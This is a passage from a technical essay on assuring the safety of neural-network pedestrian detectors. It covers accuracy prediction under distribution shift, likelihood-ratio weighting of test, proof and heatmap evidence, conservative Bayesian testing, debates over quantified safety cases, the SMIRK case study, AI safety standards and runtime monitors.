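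The relation doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found it was weak for tissue images from different hospitals and for some artificial distortions. Baek and colleagues report that in such cases agreement usually departs from a line too, which gives engineers some warning.

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested ways to predict which blood-cell classifiers would do well on images taken under changed conditions. Accuracy on the original images hardly predicted this, with a rank correlation of 0.27 (1 would mean a perfect ranking). An estimate based on agreement reached 0.88, and a measure of how evenly a model's answers are spread over the cell types reached 0.89. But the test images contained equal numbers of each type. When the researchers made the mix uneven, as it is in real blood, the evenness measure failed consistently. They did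 not test agreement on the uneven mix.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for such predictions, found that agreement ranked performance well even where the models were poorly calibrated. A good ranking is enough to choose between detectors, but not to show that one meets a safety requirement, because every estimate could be ten percentage points too high without changing the order.

For object detectors, *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) estimates accuracy from how much the predicted boxes move when some of the network's internal features are randomly switched off. The researchers made 500 labelled sets of images by transforming ten original collections. They used the sets from nine collections to fit a formula that predicts average precision from box stability, then tested it on the sets from the tenth. *Automated Model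 Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) also fits its estimate to altered images, with distortions of varying strength. Either formula could fail in conditions unlike those it was fitted to. The estimates can also be too coarse for strict requirements. If the requirement is at most one miss in 10,000, an error of one percentage point in the estimate is a hundred times the permitted rate.

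Every method of this kind must assume something about how the new conditions differ from the old. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) states two such assumptions. One is that the images change but the right answer for any given image does not. The other is that the classes become more or less common but each still looks the same. Both assumptions may fail when the new images are taken at night in a district with fewer pedestrians.

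### Measuring the link to error

A confidence score or other indicator is evidence about errors only where someone has measured how it relates to them. That measurement is a test result, obtained in particular conditions with a particular version of the network, and it has the same weaknesses as any other test result. For example, a measurement made on dry roads supports conclusions only about dry roads.

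Measuring the relation between an indicator and the error rate can also take as much testing as measuring the error rate directly. Suppose engineers want to treat boxes that score above 0.99 as wrong at most once in 10,000 times. They need 30,000 independent boxes with such scores and no errors, by the $3/n$ rule, and this test would not measure how often the model fails to draw a box around a person. Indicators save effort mainly when the team has already measured the relation and has good reason to think it still holds.

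### Indicators that become targets

An indicator that correlates with errors may stop doing so once developers optimise for it, because training and selection favour any change that improves its value, whether or not the change reduces errors. Neuron coverage had this problem when test generators used it as a goal.

Oksuz and colleagues showed how easily this can happen with calibration by adding one-pixel boxes with a score of zero to a detector's output. Because these boxes are never correct, their score of zero is perfectly calibrated. The calibration error fell as more boxes were added, while average precision stayed the same. In the example above, adding 90 of them to the ten boxes would lower the ECE from 0.17 to 0.017 without detecting any more people. A detector that produces many low-scoring background boxes can lower its calibration error in the same way, even if nobody intended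 it.

A benchmark's conventions can have a similar effect. Researchers commonly measure detectors' calibration on boxes with confidence scores above 0.3. Kuzucu and colleagues compared several methods at different thresholds and found that Cal-DETR, a detector trained to be well calibrated, was the best only at 0.3. Plain temperature scaling beat it at every other threshold they tested.

Selecting a detector by its confidence scores can go wrong even if nobody changes the training. Suppose a team has two versions of a detector and only unlabelled night images. Version A has an average score of 0.70 and 70% of its boxes are correct, while version B has an average score of 0.90 and 60% are correct. If the team picks the version with the higher average score, it gets the worse detector. Some methods adapt a detector to new conditions by training it on its own confident predictions. *Generalization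 Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that this can amplify false alarms when the scores are no longer calibrated.

An indicator can remain reliable even when a network is trained to improve it. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) found that classifiers that learned calibration during training were generally calibrated as well as or better than classifiers recalibrated afterwards. This training used labels, so it would have penalised the network for raising its confidence in wrong answers. A team without labels from the new conditions cannot check confidence against correct answers in this way.

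## Comparing and combining the weight of the evidence

A safety engineer may have 3,000 clean tests, a passed heatmap review and 100 robustness proofs for the same detector. All three count in the detector's favour, but the engineer cannot add them up because they have no common unit. The likelihood ratio expresses the weight of each on the same scale.

### Likelihood ratios

Take a result $E$ and two rival hypotheses about the detector, $H_1$ and $H_2$. The likelihood ratio is

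$$\frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)},$$

which is how many times likelier the result is if $H_1$ is true than if $H_2$ is true. A result that is equally likely under both has a ratio of 1 and gives no reason to prefer either. The statistician I. J. Good took the logarithm of this ratio as a measure of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend measures of this kind for judging how well evidence separates a claim from its negation.

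The ratio also shows how far someone should change their mind:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{old odds}.$$

A result with a ratio of 15 should raise confidence in $H_1$ to 94% for someone who starts at even odds, but only to 13% for someone who starts at 1 to 100.

High confidence after a test therefore doesn't mean that the test was strong. In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby work through, correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33% of the time, a ratio of only 3. A pass raises confidence that the software is correct from the 98.5% implied by the starting assumptions to 99.5%.

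### Three results for the pedestrian detector

The numbers in these three cases are invented for illustration.

Suppose a detector misses either one pedestrian in 10,000 or one in 1,000, and it gets through 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. The ratio in favour of the better rate is

$$\frac{0.9999^{3000}}{0.999^{3000}} \approx \frac{0.741}{0.050} \approx 15 .$$

A single miss in the same test would cut this likelihood ratio to about 1.5. The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the rival is a detector that misses one pedestrian in 5,000, the same clean run gives a ratio of only 1.35.

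Suppose a team has tried its heatmap review on models with and without planted shortcuts, and reviewers passed 90% of the sound models and 60% of the flawed ones. A pass then has a ratio of 1.5. A fail is more informative, because flawed models fail four times as often as sound ones. Matching the 3,000 clean tests would take seven passed reviews even if the reviewers made their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all look at the same heatmaps. The ratio of 1.5 is also an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 2.2 if the trial used 20 models of each kind.

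Finally, suppose a verifier reports that no change of up to two brightness steps makes the detector lose the pedestrian in any of 100 images. Each image, together with all its versions within that limit, forms a region. If the verifier has no bugs, all 100 regions are safe. If it reports a proof for 90% of safe regions and for one in 1,000 unsafe ones, each reported proof has a likelihood ratio of 900 in favor of safety.

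These proofs say almost nothing about how often the detector fails on the road. If a share $q$ of real inputs falls inside the proved regions, the overall failure rate is

$$p = (1-q)\,p_{\text{outside}} .$$

For 100 such small regions, $q$ is practically zero. The original images might count as 100 clean tests, with a ratio of 1.1, but not if the engineers chose images that the detector already handled correctly. If the regions somehow held half of all real inputs, the tester could show a miss rate below one in 10,000 with 15,000 clean cases from the other half, instead of 30,000 from all inputs.

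| Result | Hypotheses compared | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tests, no miss | Misses 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 94% |
| 3,000 tests, one miss | Misses 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Heatmap review passed | Sound or flawed reasons | 1.5 | 60% |
| Heatmap review failed | Sound or flawed reasons | 0.25 | 20% |
| Proof for one region | Region safe or unsafe | 900 | 99.9% |
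| Proofs for 100 regions | Misses 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 at most | 52% |

### Which claim each result supports, and what happens in larger networks

The hypotheses in the table differ because the three methods mainly address different claims about the detector. Increasing complexity in the internal state also affects the methods differently.

| Evidence | Claim it supports most directly | Effect of a more complex internal state |
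|---|---|---|
| Clean tests on random scenes | Few failures across the operating domain | None on the bound |
| Proofs around chosen images | Stability under small changes to those images | Longer running times, looser bounds or no answer |
| Passed review of a proxy | Decisions for the right reasons | Faithfulness becomes harder to check |

As with the zero-failure bound, the size of the network makes no difference to the ratio for clean tests.

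Proofs depend on what happens inside the network. In the earlier example with two pixels, interval arithmetic gave twice the true maximum. If each of ten layers doubled the range like this, the final bound would be about 1,000 times too wide. Branching can tighten the bound, but the computation required grows rapidly. As the VGG-16 results showed, an engineer can often still get a proof for a large network by allowing only smaller changes to the input.

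The difficulty with a proxy is finding out whether it still reflects what the network computes. Engineers can switch off filters and see whether the output changes as the proxy predicts. Because features interact, engineers would also need to switch off filters in pairs. The last backbone layer of YOLOv3 has 1,024 filters, which form about 524,000 pairs. At one second per pair, testing them all on a single image would take six days, and testing the roughly 159 million pairs in the whole backbone would take five years. In practice, engineers check a small sample, which covers a smaller share of the possible interactions as networks grow. If the review misses more flaws as a result, its ratio moves towards 1. A review that passes 80% of flawed models instead of 60% has a ratio of only 1.1.

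These trends follow from how the methods work, and their speed is a separate question. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls for a systematic evaluation of how much each analysis technique improves confidence, and when.

### Blind spots that tests and reviews share

Engineers can multiply likelihood ratios if the results concern the same two hypotheses and are independent under each of them. Suppose a good detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, while a flawed one relies on traffic lights and misses one in 1,000. A clean test and a passed review then have a combined ratio of about 22, which raises the probability that the detector is good from 50% to 96%.

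Suppose that half of all flawed detectors fail only at night, and that the test cases and the reviewed images both come from daytime drives. These detectors will pass both checks as often as sound ones do, so the combined ratio falls from 22 to 1.9, and more daytime tests and reviews can never raise it above 2. If a tenth of flawed detectors had a flaw that neither check could reveal, the limit would be 10. A modest number of night images would add more evidence than any number of further daytime checks.

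Bloomfield and Rushby handle the same problem with a "sideclaim", a separate statement of the conditions under which a step in the argument holds. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. But if the assessors are only 90% sure that the methods are diverse and independent enough, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get just under 90%. This is lower than the confidence from testing alone because the calculation assumes zero confidence when the sideclaim is false. When nobody can justify independence, Bloomfield and Rushby offer the more cautious rule of taking the higher of the two confidences, here 95%.

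### Adding a proof to a test

Safety engineers have long hoped that different kinds of argument would protect against each other's weaknesses, as redundant components do in a system. Bloomfield and Littlewood examined this idea in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. Littlewood and Wright (2007) mathematically analysed an argument with two parts, which they call legs, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*.

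The claim in Littlewood and Wright's model is that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The testing leg is a run of tests without failures, as judged by an oracle, which decides whether each output was correct. The proof leg is a successful verification of the system against its specification. The specification and the oracle can each be wrong. They make the worst-case assumptions that every system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

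Combining two lines of evidence often reduces doubt. With one set of plausible numbers and 4,602 tests without a failure, each line alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and both together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, about a third of the correct figure, because it assumes that the two lines are independent.

How much it helps depends heavily on whether the specification and the oracle tend to be wrong together. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong then too, which is more than 400 times as high.

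Littlewood and Wright also found numbers for which a successful proof lowers confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

A likelihood ratio explains this result. In this example, a system always passes verification against a wrong specification but passes against a correct one less than 1% of the time, because hardly any system is perfect. A successful proof is therefore nearly 120 times more likely if the specification is wrong, so it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to 3.9%. When the specification is wrong, the oracle is nearly always wrong too, so the clean tests lose most of their value.

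Testing alone can have the same effect. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run makes it more likely that the oracle is missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these numbers are unlikely to match what real experts believe, such as the initial near-certainty that the specification is correct. They take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. They found no case in which adding clean tests to a successful proof lowered confidence.

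For a pedestrian detector, the labels are the test oracle and also define what a robustness proof has to show. If the labelling instructions leave out people in wheelchairs, testers won't count a missed wheelchair user as an error, and no engineer will attempt a proof around that person's bounding box. The testing and the proof then both succeed because of the same omission. Suspiciously good results on difficult scenes are a good reason to recheck the labels.

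### Prior evidence that shortens testing

Engineers usually have some opinion about the detector before they test it. Ordinary Bayesian methods require them to express it as a complete probability distribution over failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits it.

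*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who states only how confident they are that a failure rate is below some limit. Such a statement can support little by itself. If an expert is 99% confident that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, the remaining 1% of their belief could all be that it misses every pedestrian. The expected miss rate could then be about 1%, a hundred times the stated limit.

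Clean tests quickly rule out such extreme cases. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a theorem for automated vehicles that starts from a prior confidence $\theta$ that the system meets an engineering goal $g$, which is stricter than the required failure rate $r$. In the least favourable case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and any other system only just fails the requirement, since these two are the hardest to tell apart. After $n$ clean cases, confidence that the failure rate is at most $r$ is then at least

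$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-r)^n} .$$

Suppose the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and the engineers aimed for one in 100,000. Reaching 95% confidence takes the following number of clean cases:

| Prior confidence that the goal was met | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 60% | 28,200 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

The usual zero-failure test takes about 30,000 cases. A weak prior belief doesn't reduce that number, but 90% prior confidence cuts it by nearly three quarters, because the prior odds are already 9 to 1 and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The tests then need to raise the odds by a factor of only 2.1.

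The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the prior. An engineer who wants to skip 22,000 tests is relying on a belief, held with 90% confidence, that the miss rate is below one in 100,000. Establishing this by testing alone would take about 230,000 cases without a miss, roughly ten times as many as the engineer would skip.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes getting this belief from the work done while developing the network, including formal verification of its robustness. It also says that local robustness does not by itself justify a claim about the whole system. For example, the 100 proofs above, with a ratio of 1.1, would raise an engineer's confidence only from 50% to 52%, far short of 90%. A prior based on earlier test results would be stronger, but the engineers must not count the same tests again.

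A miss during the test greatly reduces confidence. When the data include failures, the calculation also needs a lower limit on the failure rate, because a detector that never fails could not have produced them. If that limit is one in a million and the detector misses one pedestrian in the 8,300 cases, the least favourable distribution changes, and confidence falls to about 17% from the 90% that the engineers started with.

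The theorems also assume independent cases and unchanging conditions. Zhao and colleagues report a belief among researchers that dependence between cases hardly matters when failures are rare or absent, though they want further study. This is hard to accept for consecutive video frames, since the 30,000 frames in the earlier example were equivalent to about 970 independent cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to cases that may be dependent.

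Retraining also raises the question of whether earlier test results still count as evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests to be run on the version of the software that the claim is about. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes results that allow evidence from before a software change to be used after it. Some of these results assume that the change was an improvement, and for a retrained detector that assumption needs its own evidence.

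### Should a safety case have a number?

A full safety case combines dozens or hundreds of claims, most of which are not supported by a test count. There is disagreement over whether engineers should calculate an overall confidence from these claims.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examined twelve such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway found examples with implausible results for nine of the twelve. In one example, the safety of a system depended on having a complete list of hazards. Raising confidence in the list from 85% to 99.9% raised confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 90.0%, and lowering confidence in the list to 0.01% still left confidence in safety at 86.4%.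 Most of the techniques' developers had offered a worked example with a plausible answer, but no experiment or historical study showing that the answers were right. Graydon and Holloway want much more validation before anyone uses such numbers to approve a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach, Assurance 2.0, avoids these examples. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and search for "defeaters", specific reasons why it might be wrong. They calculate confidence only for arguments that survive. An argument that relies on a hazard list with 0.01% confidence would be rejected before this step, and calculating its confidence anyway would give 0.009%. For a list with 85% confidence, their method gives 76.5%.

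This deals with the extreme examples better than the moderate ones. Graydon and Holloway also criticise methods that hide one weak claim among many strong ones. Suppose a safety case covers 20 equally important hazards, with 99% confidence for 19 of them and 60% for the one involving children at night. The average confidence is 97%. Under Assurance 2.0, the logical check should catch the weak claim, but only if the assessors decide that 60% is too low to call a claim true.

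The choice of formula also has a large effect on the combined confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby list several rules for combining three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, and the results range from 55% to 99.7% depending on how the claims relate. They no longer recommend their own earlier rules for general use, because those rules gave very low values for nearly every large argument.

Mistakes in the inputs are also easy to miss. In the software example above, Bloomfield and Rushby's published table gives incorrect software at most a 30% chance of passing its tests, so the 33% they report cannot have come from that table. The error is harmless because they say that the inputs were "plucked from the air" and recommend such models mainly for exploring what would happen if an assumption changed.

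*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) shows how a missing premise can make a calculated confidence meaningless. Their pedestrian detector sometimes draws boxes that are too small, so a further step makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. The safety argument had two premises, that the enlarged boxes cover every labelled box in the training data and that the training data faithfully represent the operating domain. When Cheng and colleagues wrote the argument as logical formulas and gave it to a theorem prover, the conclusion did not follow. They had to add the premise that each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

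Dempster-Shafer theory would have missed the gap. It lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted, for example 70% for "safe", 10% for "unsafe" and 20% for "don't know", and has rules for combining such judgements. An assessor with full confidence in the two original premises could calculate 100% confidence in safety, even though the labels might leave out people's feet. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a result is only an upper bound. The same objection applies to any method that calculates confidence from a list of premises without checking that the conclusion follows from them. It supports Bloomfield and Rushby's decision to check the logic first, though a theorem prover can't check whether the premises are true.

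Rueß and Burton side with the critics and see no plausible justification for relying on these methods in safety engineering without strong evidence that their results are trustworthy. They describe an alternative in which engineers list the sources of doubt and try to remove them one by one, recording their reasons instead of a probability. Zhao and colleagues accept that probabilities are controversial for conventional software, but argue that claims about machine learning are naturally probabilistic because of its inherent uncertainty.

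Engineers also complain about the effort. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated how long three methods would take for an argument with about 350 claims and items of evidence. Their own method, Certus, which uses verbal levels of belief, would take 13 hours, a Bayesian network 14 hours and a Dempster-Shafer method 26 hours. In the worst case, without default settings, Certus would require more than 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the Bayesian network.

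These figures come from a model rather than from timing people. Diemert and Weber assume that each judgement about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, so these judgements account for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. If each took an hour, the total would be about 134 hours. Even an hour is short for evidence about a neural network. Measuring how often a heatmap review passes flawed models, for example, could take weeks.

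## How safety cases and standards use the three kinds of evidence

A safety case has to show which evidence supports which claim, whether or not it quantifies overall confidence. Engineers often draw this as a diagram in goal structuring notation. A goal is a claim, such as "the system is acceptably safe to operate". A strategy explains how engineers break a goal into smaller ones, and a solution is the evidence at the end of a branch, such as a test report. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications.

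### A safety argument as a diagram

Schwalbe and Schels drew a template of this kind for neural networks. Slightly simplified, the part about faults in the network looks like this:

- Goal: the system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Strategy: consider every hazard and every network fault that could lead to it.
    - Goal: the system prevents, detects or mitigates remaining faults.
    - Goal: systematic faults in the network are unlikely.
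      - Strategy: consider each way of finding faults.
        - Goal: the network performs safely on a representative test set.
        - Goal: the network uses correct concepts and relations.
        - Goal: the network is robust to relevant perturbations.

The last three goals need different evidence:

| Goal | Suitable evidence | Main kind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on a representative test set | Results on test cases from all relevant sources | Testing |
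| Correct concepts and relations | Concept probes, heatmaps, feature visualisation, extracted rules | Inspection through a proxy |
| Robust to relevant perturbations | Robustness proofs, smoothing, searches for adversarial examples | Formal and semi-formal methods |

The match isn't exact, because Schwalbe and Schels also put formal verification under the goal about concepts. They put it there because a solver can check a rule such as "a head belongs to a pedestrian" once engineers can read "head" from the network. They worked on concept probes because they found that this branch lacked quantitative methods.

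The template also relies on the unstated assumption that every dangerous fault would show up in at least one of the three branches. That assumption fails if, for example, all three omit wheelchair users.

Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, question the robustness branch because nobody can predict all future inputs, which makes it unclear what claim a proof around individual inputs would support. They see more immediate value in checking the ordinary code around the network. A standard analysis tool they ran on YOLO's source code found unchecked memory operations that could load incorrect but plausible weights. None of the three branches would necessarily reveal such a bug, because it can appear after engineers have finished testing the network.

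### SMIRK's requirements and results

SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system with the rule engine, has a complete public safety case. Its developers followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process from the University of York. The six stages of AMLAS cover the argument's scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with its own argument, and together the stages require 34 documents, data sets and other items.

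SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. If it finds one, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second neural network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the object resembles the training data by compressing the relevant part of the image and trying to restore it. If the restoration is poor, which suggests an unfamiliar object, SMIRK doesn't brake.

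The developers trained the detector on three simulated human figures, tested it on two others during development and kept three more for the final verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not helped to develop the network ran this last test. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
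|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The complete SMIRK system fails the requirement in the last row, which allows only 1% as written. The developers compared the result with a limit of 3% instead and concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

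The 93% limit comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The developers checked that SMIRK could meet it, but that doesn't show the limit is strict enough for a real road.

The verification set has 208,884 images, but its pedestrian images come from only 1,848 scenarios with three figures, so it provides much less independent evidence than 208,884 unrelated images would.

### The construction worker

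SMIRK can meet its limit on false positives only with the anomaly detector, but adding the detector raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. In the results for separate groups, 92% of the additional misses involved the construction worker, probably because he looked unlike the three figures in the training data. SMIRK met the 7% limit on misses on average, but the published counts imply that it missed the construction worker in 8% to 9% of images within 50 metres. The developers had identified children as the most difficult group.

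In the running system, once the anomaly detector rejects an object, the object stays rejected. One wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking for a whole encounter, which a per-image miss rate doesn't measure.

SMIRK's developers had a reason to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. The system only assists a driver, who can still brake for a pedestrian it misses but can do little about sudden, unnecessary braking. This reasoning would not apply to a driverless car.

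They also tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations to cover every pair of conditions, and in 25 variants with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK braked in all 50. In two of the original 25, the car still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 to 20 metres away. Even if the 50 scenarios had been a random sample, this result would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of cases.

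### Evidence missing from SMIRK's safety case

Besides testing, the developers held a hazard workshop, ran automated checks on the data and carried out two formal inspections, which covered the requirements and the data specification but not the network. They left out formal verification because they considered it less mature than testing for a network as complex as YOLOv5. They did not use heatmaps or other explanations of the detector's outputs either.

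Under the template, SMIRK has evidence from a test set and some evidence of robustness, from tests with different poses, sizes and appearances. It has no direct evidence that the detector uses the right concepts. This gap matters because the detector could not distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes until the developers added images of cylinders to the training data. Before that, it may have learned to detect almost any object on an otherwise empty road.

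SMIRK's developers acknowledge that little except the clouds varies in the simulated scenes, and that all pedestrians have the same radar signature. They switched off the anomaly detector for objects within 10 metres because it was too unreliable at that range. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their industrial partners were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability, which may help explain why so few complete safety cases are public.

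Feifel's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, takes a different approach to the missing branch, using a detector that recognises people by their body parts. Training groups the internal values for each body part together and separates them from those for other parts, so a reviewer can see which parts a detection is based on. Because these body-part concepts are part of the detector's own calculation, the reviewer depends less on a separate proxy. But the network's concept of a "leg" may still include something that often appears next to legs, such as a shadow, so engineers would have to test for this. Feifel also notes that automated driving still has no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument.

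### Standards in late 2026

SMIRK's developers also used ISO 21448, a standard for hazards caused by a system's limited abilities rather than by a malfunction. They point out that such standards set high-level requirements for a safety case but leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

The car industry's main document on AI safety is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It covers machine learning in general and doesn't focus on the details of deep neural networks. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publication.

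The replacement is at an early stage. ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, as a project in 2026. *Part 2*, on general requirements, was still a preliminary item in March. Work on two supporting reports began in June. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

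ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, applies across industries. It covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. The certification company Nemko explains in *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that the document offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, has three parts. The third, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and the comment period for a draft closed in April 2026.

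In a 2026 paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it expects developers to provide evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. That evidence includes verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring and data quality controls. EASA opened its first consultation on AI rules in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

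The published scopes of the ISO and ISO/IEC documents give no numerical thresholds for coverage, robustness or explanation quality, though a scope statement would not necessarily include them. EASA's list of evidence types gives no thresholds either. The new project on methods and metrics suggests that the car industry has not yet settled how to measure these properties. A team that wants to rely on 90% neuron coverage, for example, has to justify both the measure and the number.

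### How a monitor reduces the burden on the network

Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues concluded in 2020 that verification and validation alone cannot give enough confidence in a perception network. Engineers also need measures during development and in the rest of the system, because tests, proofs and proxies each leave gaps. In the template, the system measures support the goal of preventing, detecting or mitigating the remaining faults.

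Suppose the network misses a share $p$ of pedestrians, and a monitor detects a share $d$ of those misses in time for a safe response. The complete system then misses

$$p_{\text{system}} = (1-d)\,p .$$

If the system may miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90% of the network's misses, the network may miss one in 1,000. Testers then need to run the network through about 3,000 pedestrian encounters without a miss, instead of 30,000.

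But they also have to show that the monitor catches 90% of the misses. For 95% confidence, it must catch 29 misses out of 29. A network that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 takes about 29,000 random encounters to produce that many misses, so almost all of the reduction in testing disappears. A monitor reduces the testing only if engineers can show that it works that well another way, such as by staging misses or using a monitor simple enough to verify with conventional methods.

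A system's error rates also depend on how its parts are combined. Suppose two independent sensors each miss one pedestrian in 100. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses one in 10,000, but a false alarm from either sensor can trigger the brakes. If both sensors must agree, false alarms are rarer, but the car misses about one pedestrian in 50. SMIRK works the second way, braking only when the radar, the detector and the later checks all agree.

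### Verifying the monitor

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, argue for monitoring a network's behaviour in operation instead of trying to verify its internal workings. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language, and software converts it into a small monitoring program. One rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

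They tested this with a YOLOv4 detector in a driving simulator. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with glare, fog or partly hidden people, the detector broke the rule 31 times and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. With so few failures, the monitor's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. Its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%. In a town with 100 pedestrian encounters an hour, that rate would cause almost four unnecessary interventions an hour.

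The monitor missed two failures because the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor checked its rule correctly, but the rule didn't cover this kind of error. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has the pedestrians' true positions, which a car on the road lacks. The monitor can detect when a tracked person suddenly disappears, but it has nothing to track if the detector never reported the person. To catch that miss, the car needs another source of information, such as lidar.

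A learned monitor can react to unfamiliar images that no written rule describes, but it shares the problems of the network it is supposed to check. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, rejected the construction worker in thousands of images in which the main detector had found him. A safety case that relies on such a monitor needs evidence about the monitor's own errors, including separate results for groups of people missing from its training data.
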